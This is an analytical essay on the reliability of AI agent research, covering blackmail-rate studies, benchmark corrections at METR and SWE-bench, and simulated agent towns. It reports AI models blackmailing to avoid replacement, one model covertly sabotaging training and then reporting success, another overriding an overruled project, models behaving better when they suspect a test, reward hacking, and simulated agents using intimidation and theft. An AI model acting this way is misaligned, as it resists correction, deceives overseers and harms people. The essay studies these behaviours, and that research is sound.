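| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
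| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict. The blackmail was therefore a response to the pressure in the scenario, not just to the discovery of an affair.

With 100 responses, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points, so chance cannot explain the large gaps between models. But all 100 responses answer the same prompt, so they don't show how much behaviour would change in a slightly different situation. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%.

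Anthropic also revised the prompt repeatedly to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, misbehave more often, so their high rates partly reflect those revisions. The rates for other companies' models are a fairer test because Anthropic did not use those models to revise the prompt. Several of them still blackmailed Kyle in about 80% of responses or more. None of these rates measures how often models blackmail people in ordinary work, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

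### The objection about one line

Critics soon argued that the result came from a single line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. In that line, the researchers told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the early reactions. One commenter, Wyatt Walls, pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on this line, and another, 1a3orn, suggested that the researchers had hinted at the behaviour they went on to find. Aengus Lynch, a co-author of the study, replied that the behaviour persisted when they removed the line.

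If so, the line is not necessary for blackmail. But the reply, as quoted, doesn't include a rate. If removing the line cut the rate from 96% to 30%, the blackmail would still persist, but the line would have mattered a great deal.

thezvi argues that the behaviour cannot depend too much on one line because many different models show it. This argument is weak, because Lynch's team gave the other models the same prompts without modification. If the line was responsible, it could have influenced all of them, and their agreement would be a shared error.

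The writer Nostalgebraist, who had called the research unserious, rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. Thezvi reports that Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, which surprised Nostalgebraist, but that the disputed line seemed important in the rewritten version. This does not contradict Lynch, because a line can be essential in a mild scenario but unnecessary in one that already puts the model under heavy pressure.

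Anthropic's own experiments confirm that a few lines in the prompt can change the blackmail rate a lot. Adding rules against harmful behaviour, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. In another experiment, Anthropic added a notice telling the model to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model concluded that it was in a test in 324 of 500 responses and in a real deployment in 107. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the first group and 55.1% of the second. The combined rate was 19%, or about 80 of 431 responses, far below the rates without the notice.

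The difference between 6.5% and 55.1% is a reason to suspect that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. It does not prove that believing the situation was real caused more blackmail, because the researchers did not assign the belief at random, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its action.

A broader objection was that the scenario is too contrived to matter. thezvi replies that the purpose of such work is to find places where models behave badly, and that even one example is useful. This is a good defence of the study as evidence that models can behave badly. A developer can use an example to find and fix flaws without knowing how often it would arise. Estimating the risk of deploying a model also requires knowing which real situations resemble the scenario and how common they are, which the study did not try to measure.

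### Tests with newer models

Later tests differ in how much of the original they keep. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, comes closest to a rebuild. It repeats two of the original scenarios, one with blackmail and one with corporate espionage, and collects three responses for each of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method. None of the 48 responses contained the harmful action, but some hit the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal.

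Three responses per combination are very few. A model that blackmailed Kyle half the time would still give three harmless responses one time in eight. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the blackmail rate for each combination is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Pooling all 48 responses lowers the bound to 6%, but only if every combination has the same rate.

Because no combination produced any harm, the experiment also cannot show that the rebuilt scenarios still work as a test. Including an older model with a known high rate of harm would have checked this. The experiment's plan allowed for such an outcome, and *Narration-of-Thought* treats it as a failure to measure the method's effect, not as evidence that the method does nothing. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

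Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for *AM-Bench* instead. They combined seven industries with five kinds of threat, such as a shutdown or the loss of a tool, to make 35 scenarios. The agent discovers the threat and an opportunity for misconduct while doing routine office tasks. The researchers left out the original study's time pressure so that the threat itself would be the more likely cause of any misconduct. They collected 25 responses per scenario from each of ten models, or 875 per model, and had GPT-5 mini judge them.

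Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of responses on average and Gemini 3 Flash in 54.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was near zero. These rates cover many kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage, so they are not directly comparable to the blackmail rates from 2025. But they show that misconduct in newer models does not depend on the original scenario or its wording.

The 875 responses come from only 35 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about new situations than 875 independent responses would be. If all 35 scenarios were equally likely to produce misconduct, the standard error of the 62.1% would be √(0.621 × 0.379 / 875), or 1.6 points. If each scenario produced misconduct either always or never, its 25 responses would give no more information than one, and the standard error would be √(0.621 × 0.379 / 35), or 8.2 points. The true figure lies between these two values.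 The 7.5-point difference between the two Gemini models could therefore shrink or reverse on another set of scenarios, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large for that to be likely.

Some of the original researchers also searched for new failures in newer models, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, an agent works on a research project that will remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The project leader has overruled the agent's objection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a data file with zeros so that the training appeared to succeed but had no effect, and then reported success.

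They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Only one other model interfered covertly, in a single run. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed or blocked the work without permission in 11 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

The 95% interval for a rate of 11 in 20 is about 34% to 74%, and a model that never interfered in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. They also developed the scenario mainly using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody searched for a version of the scenario that would provoke it to interfere.

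Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results in both studies even though they had different authors, scenarios and scoring, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain those results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a near-zero rate of misconduct in *AM-Bench* but often overstepped its authority in the other study. Its *AM-Bench* rate therefore applies to the kinds of misconduct tested there, not to every situation where an agent might act without permission.

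### Reading a near-zero rate

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The new scores update the old one without refuting it, because they describe different models. To challenge the 96%, someone would have to run the published prompts on Claude Opus 4 and get a much lower rate, or find an error in how Anthropic classified the responses.

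A perfect score can also have several causes. The newer models may be better behaved in general. They may have learned about this scenario, which was in the news and on many websites before their training ended. They may recognise the scenario as a test, or the developer may have trained them on very similar ones.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined the last possibility. They generated scenarios similar to three of their tests, including blackmail, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave. The average misconduct rate on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%.

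This training did not reduce misconduct on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

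The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which it advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. This lowered the test scores by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth of the data and improved the results of the separate audits. Because the training differs from the test, the lower scores are more likely to reflect a general change in behaviour.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained directly on scenarios like the test, so such training does not explain the perfect scores of later Claude models. But the researchers used the test to judge which methods worked, so it influenced training and is no longer a fresh test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-zero rate in *AM-Bench* is better evidence of real improvement than a perfect score on the original test, because the benchmark's 35 scenarios came out after the model.

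### A missing instruction in the naming game

A rebuild can also go wrong because the people doing it overlook one sentence. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a 2025 experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues on how groups of agents settle on a shared convention. In each round of this "naming game", two of 24 agents each choose a letter, M or Q. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and after enough rounds the whole group usually agrees on one letter. The original study found that groups can favour one letter even when individual agents have no preference.

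Downes and colleagues listed six details that someone rebuilding the game would have to settle, such as how to lay out an agent's memory and what to do with an unreadable answer. They built a baseline from their best reading of the paper, plus seven versions that each changed one detail, and ran each version 20 times.

In the baseline, 7 of 20 groups settled on M, and agents took about 16 rounds to start coordinating almost every time. In six of the other versions, between 6 and 11 groups settled on M, which is within the range expected by chance. In the original paper, the model is told to act as an outside observer who predicts a player's choice. The last version addressed the model as the player instead, and all 20 groups settled on M after about 5 rounds.

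If the change made no difference, the chance of all 20 groups in that version settling on M while only 7 of 20 did in the baseline would be C(20, 7) / C(40, 27), or about 6 in a million. The other details may matter too, because an experiment with 20 runs per version could easily have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. Two shares have to differ by about 30 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

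Asking the model directly would not have predicted this result. With an empty memory, the model chose M 68% of the time as an observer and 59% of the time as a player. The player version started with the weaker preference but reached the unanimous outcome, which suggests that the effect arises through repeated interaction.

The original paper states the instruction, so the re-analysis does not reveal a flaw in it. Downes and colleagues also used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a higher temperature, so the original game may be less sensitive to the instruction. But a team that missed the instruction would have seen a very different pattern and might have blamed the original study. Other rebuilds would need even more guesswork. A review of 28 published simulations, published with a proposed reporting checklist, found that 77% of the details about building prompts and processing answers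 were not fully specified.

### How interaction changes a small difference

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured whether small differences in wording grow when agents respond to each other. They returned to the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where they had already found that a persona's layout can greatly change cooperation. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description of their personality and 23.0% with a more descriptive one, a difference of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3).

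The largest difference in cooperation between any two persona formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Teams that rebuilt the study with different models could therefore disagree about whether persona format is crucial or hardly matters, and each could be right about its own model. Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by at most 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt presented past rounds changed it by at most 13.8.

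To isolate the role of interaction, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Against these programs, switching GPT-5.2 from the plain to the descriptive persona changed cooperation by 27.1 points on average. Against another copy of GPT-5.2, the change was 75.2 points, or 48.1 more. Interaction also increased the effect by 46.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Feedback between players probably explains much of these increases, since one betrayal can prompt another. For DeepSeek, however, interaction reduced the effect by 8.8 points.

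So testing how a single agent reacts to a change in wording does not show how a group will react. The effect on a group can also be hard to see. In a second simulation, 100 agents posted, replied and shared messages on a social network for 15 rounds. Changing GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose left the type of action the same 99.7% of the time, so a team that checked its rebuild by counting posts, replies and shares would have found an almost perfect match. But agents chose the same target for a reply or a share only 55.1% of the time. With prose personas, they interacted more with agents who held different opinions, and the network ended up less divided.

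## When the scoring or analysis is corrected

A correction can change a published result without anyone rerunning an agent. This happened in March 2026 to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. METR had also revised it five weeks earlier for a different reason, so the two changes are easy to confuse.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it relies on estimated times.

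An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is one half. METR's live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the time horizon is not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

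METR describes the model in a research note from March 2026. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is:

- p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

- horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

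When p is 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. An agent with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, close to the corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

METR chooses the h and β that make an agent's observed successes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate. For the confidence interval, METR repeatedly redraws the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore accounts for luck in which tasks are in the suite, but not for a mistake in the fitting program, because the same program runs on every redraw.

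### New tasks in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | Old interval | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
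|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes against an old lower bound of 4.0. Falling within the old intervals is also an easy test to pass, because they describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were already in the old one.

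The measured growth became faster because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose. The time horizon had doubled every 165 days (interval 129 to 211) since 2023 in the old estimates, and every 131 days in the new ones. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means the growth rate is 26% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new horizon measures a slightly different quantity.

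To find out how much the change of software mattered, METR ran some models on both sets of tasks in both systems.

| 50% horizon (minutes) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

For o3, the new software lowered the time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks had a larger effect with either the old or the new software. METR attributes most of the January changes to the new tasks and to chance, and this comparison supports that for o3.

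### The penalty term in March 2026

METR's program had not been finding the maximum-likelihood fit. It contained an unintended penalty on steep slopes, and was maximising:

- 10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

Subtracting β² makes a flatter curve look better than the data justify. This kind of penalty, called regularisation, is a standard way to keep estimates from overreacting to noise, but METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero. On 3 March 2026, METR changed the 10 to 100,000, making the penalty negligible.

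The effect of a flatter curve on the 50% horizon depends on where most of the data lie. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on two-thirds of four-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough that it usually fails. The fitted curve has to pass near the two-thirds point, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. If a weak agent succeeds on only a third of four-minute tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere below four minutes, and flattening it lowers the horizon further.

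| Slope β | Strong agent, 50% horizon | Strong agent, 80% horizon | Weak agent, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.7 hours | 1.26 hours | 1.26 minutes |
| 0.55 | 14.1 hours | 1.13 hours | 1.13 minutes |

In this example, a small reduction in the slope raises the strong agent's 50% horizon by 11% and lowers the other two horizons by 10%. METR found the same pattern in its results. The penalty had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, and removing it lowered them by up to 20%. The penalty had reduced the 50% horizons of weak models and, generally, 80% horizons.

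Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time. Aigazine reported METR's original estimate as about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours. Two days after the correction, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a figure of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The 17% drop is small compared with these intervals. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 0.3 of the standard error that the corrected interval implies. But chance caused none of the drop, because both estimates use the same runs. The comparison only shows that the original interval already included 12 hours.

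For Claude Opus 4.5, the two changes almost cancelled out. Its horizon was 4.8 hours in the old suite and 5.3 hours after the January update. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours in METR's data file as of October 2026.

### Which conclusions survived

Growth still appeared rapid after both changes. A rough check on the March correction is to compare the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, released about 1,060 days later. Before the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, which implies 7.96 doublings, or one every 133 days. After the correction, its horizon was 12 hours, which implies 7.68 doublings, or one every 138 days. The correction reduced the newer model's horizon by about a sixth but added only five days to the doubling time.

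This fits a METR note on the measure's limitations, written before the correction by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors. The note defends the long-run trend but warns against reading much into whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. The penalty error was large enough to distort such comparisons.

Cotra's argument that progress had outrun expectations also held up. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, after the correction, Cotra considered that far too low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Those counts come directly from the runs, so they don't depend on the slope of a fitted curve.

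The exact horizons are much less secure. In its March note, METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the success curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. With the standard curve, when METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten it. Removing those failures made it steeper, so it reached 50% sooner.

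METR then tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a version with one slope for all models did best. Using METR's public data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the shared slope beat METR's method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They improved the predictions further by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

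That curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than 2-minute ones. A model whose horizon grows tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a good reason not to treat every doubling as an equal gain in ability.

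In an outside analysis from November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) also found the trend more robust than the individual estimates. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

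Since May 2026, METR's results page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The difficulty has continued with newer models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Faulty tasks and graders

The January update was partly a correction too. METR removed or changed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get credit without doing the work (reward hacking). Of the original 170 tasks, METR removed 15 and rewrote the definitions of 40, about a third in total. For another 13, it changed only its estimate of how long they take a human.

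METR does not report how many tasks it checked or how it chose them, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of the error rate in a random sample. It also introduced the repairs together with the 73 new tasks, so the published totals don't show how much of the 55% rise in GPT-5's horizon came from fixing bad tasks. METR has released the data for both versions, so a researcher could calculate horizons on the 102 tasks that did not change and compare them with the full results.

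OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified explicitly selected only tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently. Examining failures is an efficient way to find tests that reject valid repairs, but a poor way to find tests that accept bad ones, because the sample excluded tasks that o3 always passed.

The audit did not change any published score. It found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks reviewed, and the effect of removing those 82 would depend on how many of them an agent had solved. An agent that solved 350 of the 500 tasks would score 70%. If it failed all 82 flawed tasks, its score on the other 418 would be 350/418, or 84%. If it solved 40 of them, perhaps because it had memorised the expected repairs, its score would be 310/418, or 74%.

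A fairer audit checks random samples of both passes and failures. Suppose an agent passes 300 tasks and fails 200. Reviewers check 100 of each and find that 5 of the passes and 20 of the failures are wrong. Scaled up to all 500 tasks, that is 15 false passes and 40 false failures. The corrected score is (300 − 15 + 40)/500, or 65% instead of 60%. Reviewers who checked only the failures would have got 68%.

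METR checks individual runs for both false successes and false failures. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs for possible reward hacking, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. To avoid false failures, METR checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, and it adjusts the scaffold on a separate set of tasks before the main test. The checks for reward hacking can still miss a form of cheating that nobody has thought to search for.

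A model may also have seen a task's solution during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* identified 35 of the 46 task families that the original benchmark took from HCAST, one of its sources. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks without solutions. This establishes a risk of inflated scores but does not measure the inflation.

METR later measured how much its results depend on public tasks, which make up about 15% of the current suite. Without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research.

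Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the model is just good at the kind of optimisation problem in RE-Bench. If so, the higher figure contains no error, and leaving out the public tasks is an alternative analysis rather than a correction. But the result for this model depends more on a handful of tasks than on the penalty term.

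### Why a correction replaces the old estimate

Averaging helps when two estimates have separate errors that can partly cancel. An estimate and its corrected version usually come from the same runs, so they share the same luck:

- faulty estimate = true value + sampling error + bias
- corrected estimate = true value + the same sampling error

Averaging the original and corrected estimates keeps all of the sampling error and half of the bias. For Claude Opus 4.6, averaging the original 14.5 hours with the corrected 12 hours gives about 13.3 hours, which still includes half of METR's mistake. A valid correction should therefore replace the old number.

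Old numbers stay in circulation. In August 2026, an FAQ answer on METR's results page still gave GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure matches the old suite, but the January update had changed it to 3 hours 34 minutes. News reports of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 also remain online.

The rule applies only to the part of the result that was wrong. If 82 of 500 tasks have bad tests, the scores on the other 418 are still usable.

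Correcting a score makes it more accurate only if the correction adds less error than it removes. Suppose a score from 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.3 points, and a scoring mistake has made it 1 point too high. The typical total error is √(1.3² + 1²), or 1.6 points. If the team fixes the mistake but reruns only 50 tasks, the new score is unbiased but has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so the old score is usually closer to the truth. The best solution is to rescore the original runs, which removes the mistake without losing any data.

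Finally, a change counts as a correction only if the old method was wrong, not just different from what someone else would choose. METR's original and corrected fits predicted left-out results about equally well, so predictive accuracy alone does not show that the original was wrong. The stronger argument is that the program did not do the calculation METR intended and favoured flat curves without justification. Replacing separate slopes with a shared one seems to be an improvement, but using separate slopes did not make the earlier estimates wrong.

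### Looking harder for errors in unwelcome results

Valid corrections can make the average published result less accurate. Suppose that 20% of studies contain a mistake that adds 5 points to the result, and another 20% contain one that subtracts 5. Without any checking, the mistakes cancel on average. Now suppose that researchers recheck their work only when a score is disappointingly low. If they fix every mistake that lowered a result and none that raised one, the average published result will be 0.2 × 5 = 1 point too high.

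The time horizon offers plenty of material for a selective search in either direction.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty term | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
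| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher |

METR calculated the first four effects, and ErnestScribbler calculated the last. Someone who thinks AI progress is exaggerated could present the middle three rows as overdue corrections, and someone who thinks it is understated could present the last row that way. Only the penalty term was a clear mistake in the calculation. The other changes concern real weaknesses but require further assumptions.

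Estimates of models' time horizons can depend heavily on assumptions about noise in the task times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one-third and three times a task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are less accurate. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had measured human times. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, which would inflate the best models' horizons.

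Nobody can remove this noise from the data, so METR added more of it, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the adjustment is too uncertain to replace the published estimate.

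A team can guard against selective checking by choosing its checks before it sees the results and applying them to every model. METR's note reduces the danger by reporting all its alternative fits and testing them on left-out data. The corrected program also needs testing. For example, a researcher could simulate agents with known horizons and see whether the program recovers them, or a second person could recalculate the real estimates from the released data.

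### Whether admitting an error should raise trust

A published correction is evidence that a team makes mistakes, but also that it finds and reports them. Which matters more depends on how much teams differ in making mistakes and in reporting them. Suppose a careful team makes a serious mistake in 10% of its studies and reports 80% of those mistakes, while a careless team makes one in 40% of its studies and reports 10%. The careful team will publish corrections to 8% of its studies and the careless team to 4%. A reader who thought a team equally likely to be either kind should, after seeing a correction, think it 67% likely to be careful.

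If the careless team reported 30% of its mistakes, it would correct 12% of its studies, and the same reader should lower that chance to 40%. So a correction can either raise or lower trust. The absence of a correction is even less informative. With the original figures, 92% of the careful team's studies and 96% of the careless team's have no correction, but a serious mistake remains in about 2% of the careful team's uncorrected studies and 38% of the careless team's.

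The details of a correction, such as who first disclosed the error, are more useful than the fact that one was made. A team that reports its own error gives much stronger evidence of openness than one that confirms an error after outsiders publish it. In 2026, *Science* published an editorial notice about a study of chatbots and conspiracy beliefs after the researchers had reported a data error themselves. Their report is a reason to trust their openness, but the study's conclusion still has to be judged on the corrected data.

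METR's correction should raise trust for several reasons. It lowered METR's most striking estimate and has a dated entry on the results page. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists it alongside new research. In the March note, METR explains the faulty formula and looks for other weaknesses in the same analysis. However, the penalty was still in the program when METR re-estimated 14 models for the January update, so nobody had caught the mistake in the curve fitting during a major revision of the tasks and software.

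## Which write-up to trust when two disagree

When METR corrected its time horizons, it told readers which figures to use and explained the mistake in the old ones. Emergence AI published two accounts of its simulated towns that disagree on several points, and neither account explains the differences. Neither is consistently better, so readers have to compare them claim by claim.

The first account is the blog post from May 2026, and the second is the paper. On the company's website, Akkil and colleagues date the paper 6 June, although its title page has "May 2026".

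| Point | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in the mixed world | 352 | 237 |
| Claude agents in the mixed world | Turned to intimidation and theft | 3 violations in 8,168 actions |
| Claude world's record | No crimes | No crimes, but 18 confirmed lies about credits |
| World that voted most | Claude | Mixed |
| Votes in favour in the mixed world | Between 55% and 85% | Close to 55% |

### 352 crimes or 237

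The blog post does not define "crime". A Gizmodo reporter noticed this and guessed that it meant breaking the simulation's rules. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues define crimes as successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, but their GitHub page for the project also lists intimidation under the same measure. Agents intimidate each other with a separate tool, so the post probably counted uses of that tool and the paper did not. If so, the mixed world had 115 intimidations, the difference between the post's 352 crimes and the paper's 237.

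The record of Kade, which ran on Claude in the mixed world, casts doubt on this explanation. The paper's table of violations by agent lists one act of violence and two thefts for Kade, but the appendix describes the same three acts as one intimidation and two thefts. So the violence column, which should contain only punches, includes at least one intimidation. If the column includes all of them, intimidation explains none of the gap between 237 and 352, but if Kade's entry is an isolated mistake, intimidation could still explain most of the gap.

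The table and the appendix also differ on arson. Flora, a Gemini agent, set 28 fires according to the table and 56 according to the appendix. The second figure is exactly double the first, but doubling every fire in the table would raise the total only from 237 to 292. Kade mentioned 27 burned buildings when threatening Flora on day 10, and the appendix lists 12 more fires on day 12, which already makes 39. Kade may have miscounted, but the higher total fits the rest of the account better, which suggests that 237 is too low.

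The paper also gives a third count, from a language model that screened every action for violations and flagged 600 in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues advise against treating this total as a crime count, because the model counted failed attempts and treated an agent's later mention of a theft as another violation. The total also includes deception.

Readers can check the count of 237 for flaws because it comes with a definition and a breakdown by agent. The count of 352 has neither, which makes its errors harder to find but doesn't make it more reliable. Until someone recounts, "a few hundred" is about as precise as the evidence allows. For comparisons between worlds, it is also best to take every total from the same document. The usual totals for the Gemini and Grok worlds come from the blog post, so the matching figure for the mixed world is 352, even though it is unclear what that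 figure includes.

A recount would not be difficult. Someone could use the released logs to count each agent's successful punches, thefts, acts of arson and intimidations, and then check whether any combination of these counts adds up to 352 or 237.

### Whether Claude agents turned to coercion

In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they lived among other models. According to the paper, the mixed world had two Claude agents. Lovely committed no violations, and Kade committed three, all on one day and against one other agent. The blog post is right that coercion occurred, but the plural "agents" suggests a pattern, and only the paper shows how rare the coercion was.

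Akkil and colleagues treat the episode as a sign that agents pick up the norms of those around them. It is weak evidence for that, partly because Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world and only 1,826 in the Claude world. If such an episode were equally likely at every action in both worlds, it would happen in the mixed world 4,122 / (4,122 + 1,826) = 69% of the time.

The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes, which strengthens the contrast. If they were all as active as Kade, Claude agents took about 18,260 actions in that world, compared with 8,168 in the mixed world. A single episode would then fall in the mixed world 31% of the time by chance, which is still far too often to rule chance out.

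The paper also describes the mixed world's norms inconsistently. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them. Elsewhere they write that the two Claude agents kept up a research programme despite a "high-violation majority". Both phrases describe the same ten agents. Two of the ten committed 91% of the counted violations, so "low-violation majority" is the accurate description.

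### No crimes and 18 deceptions

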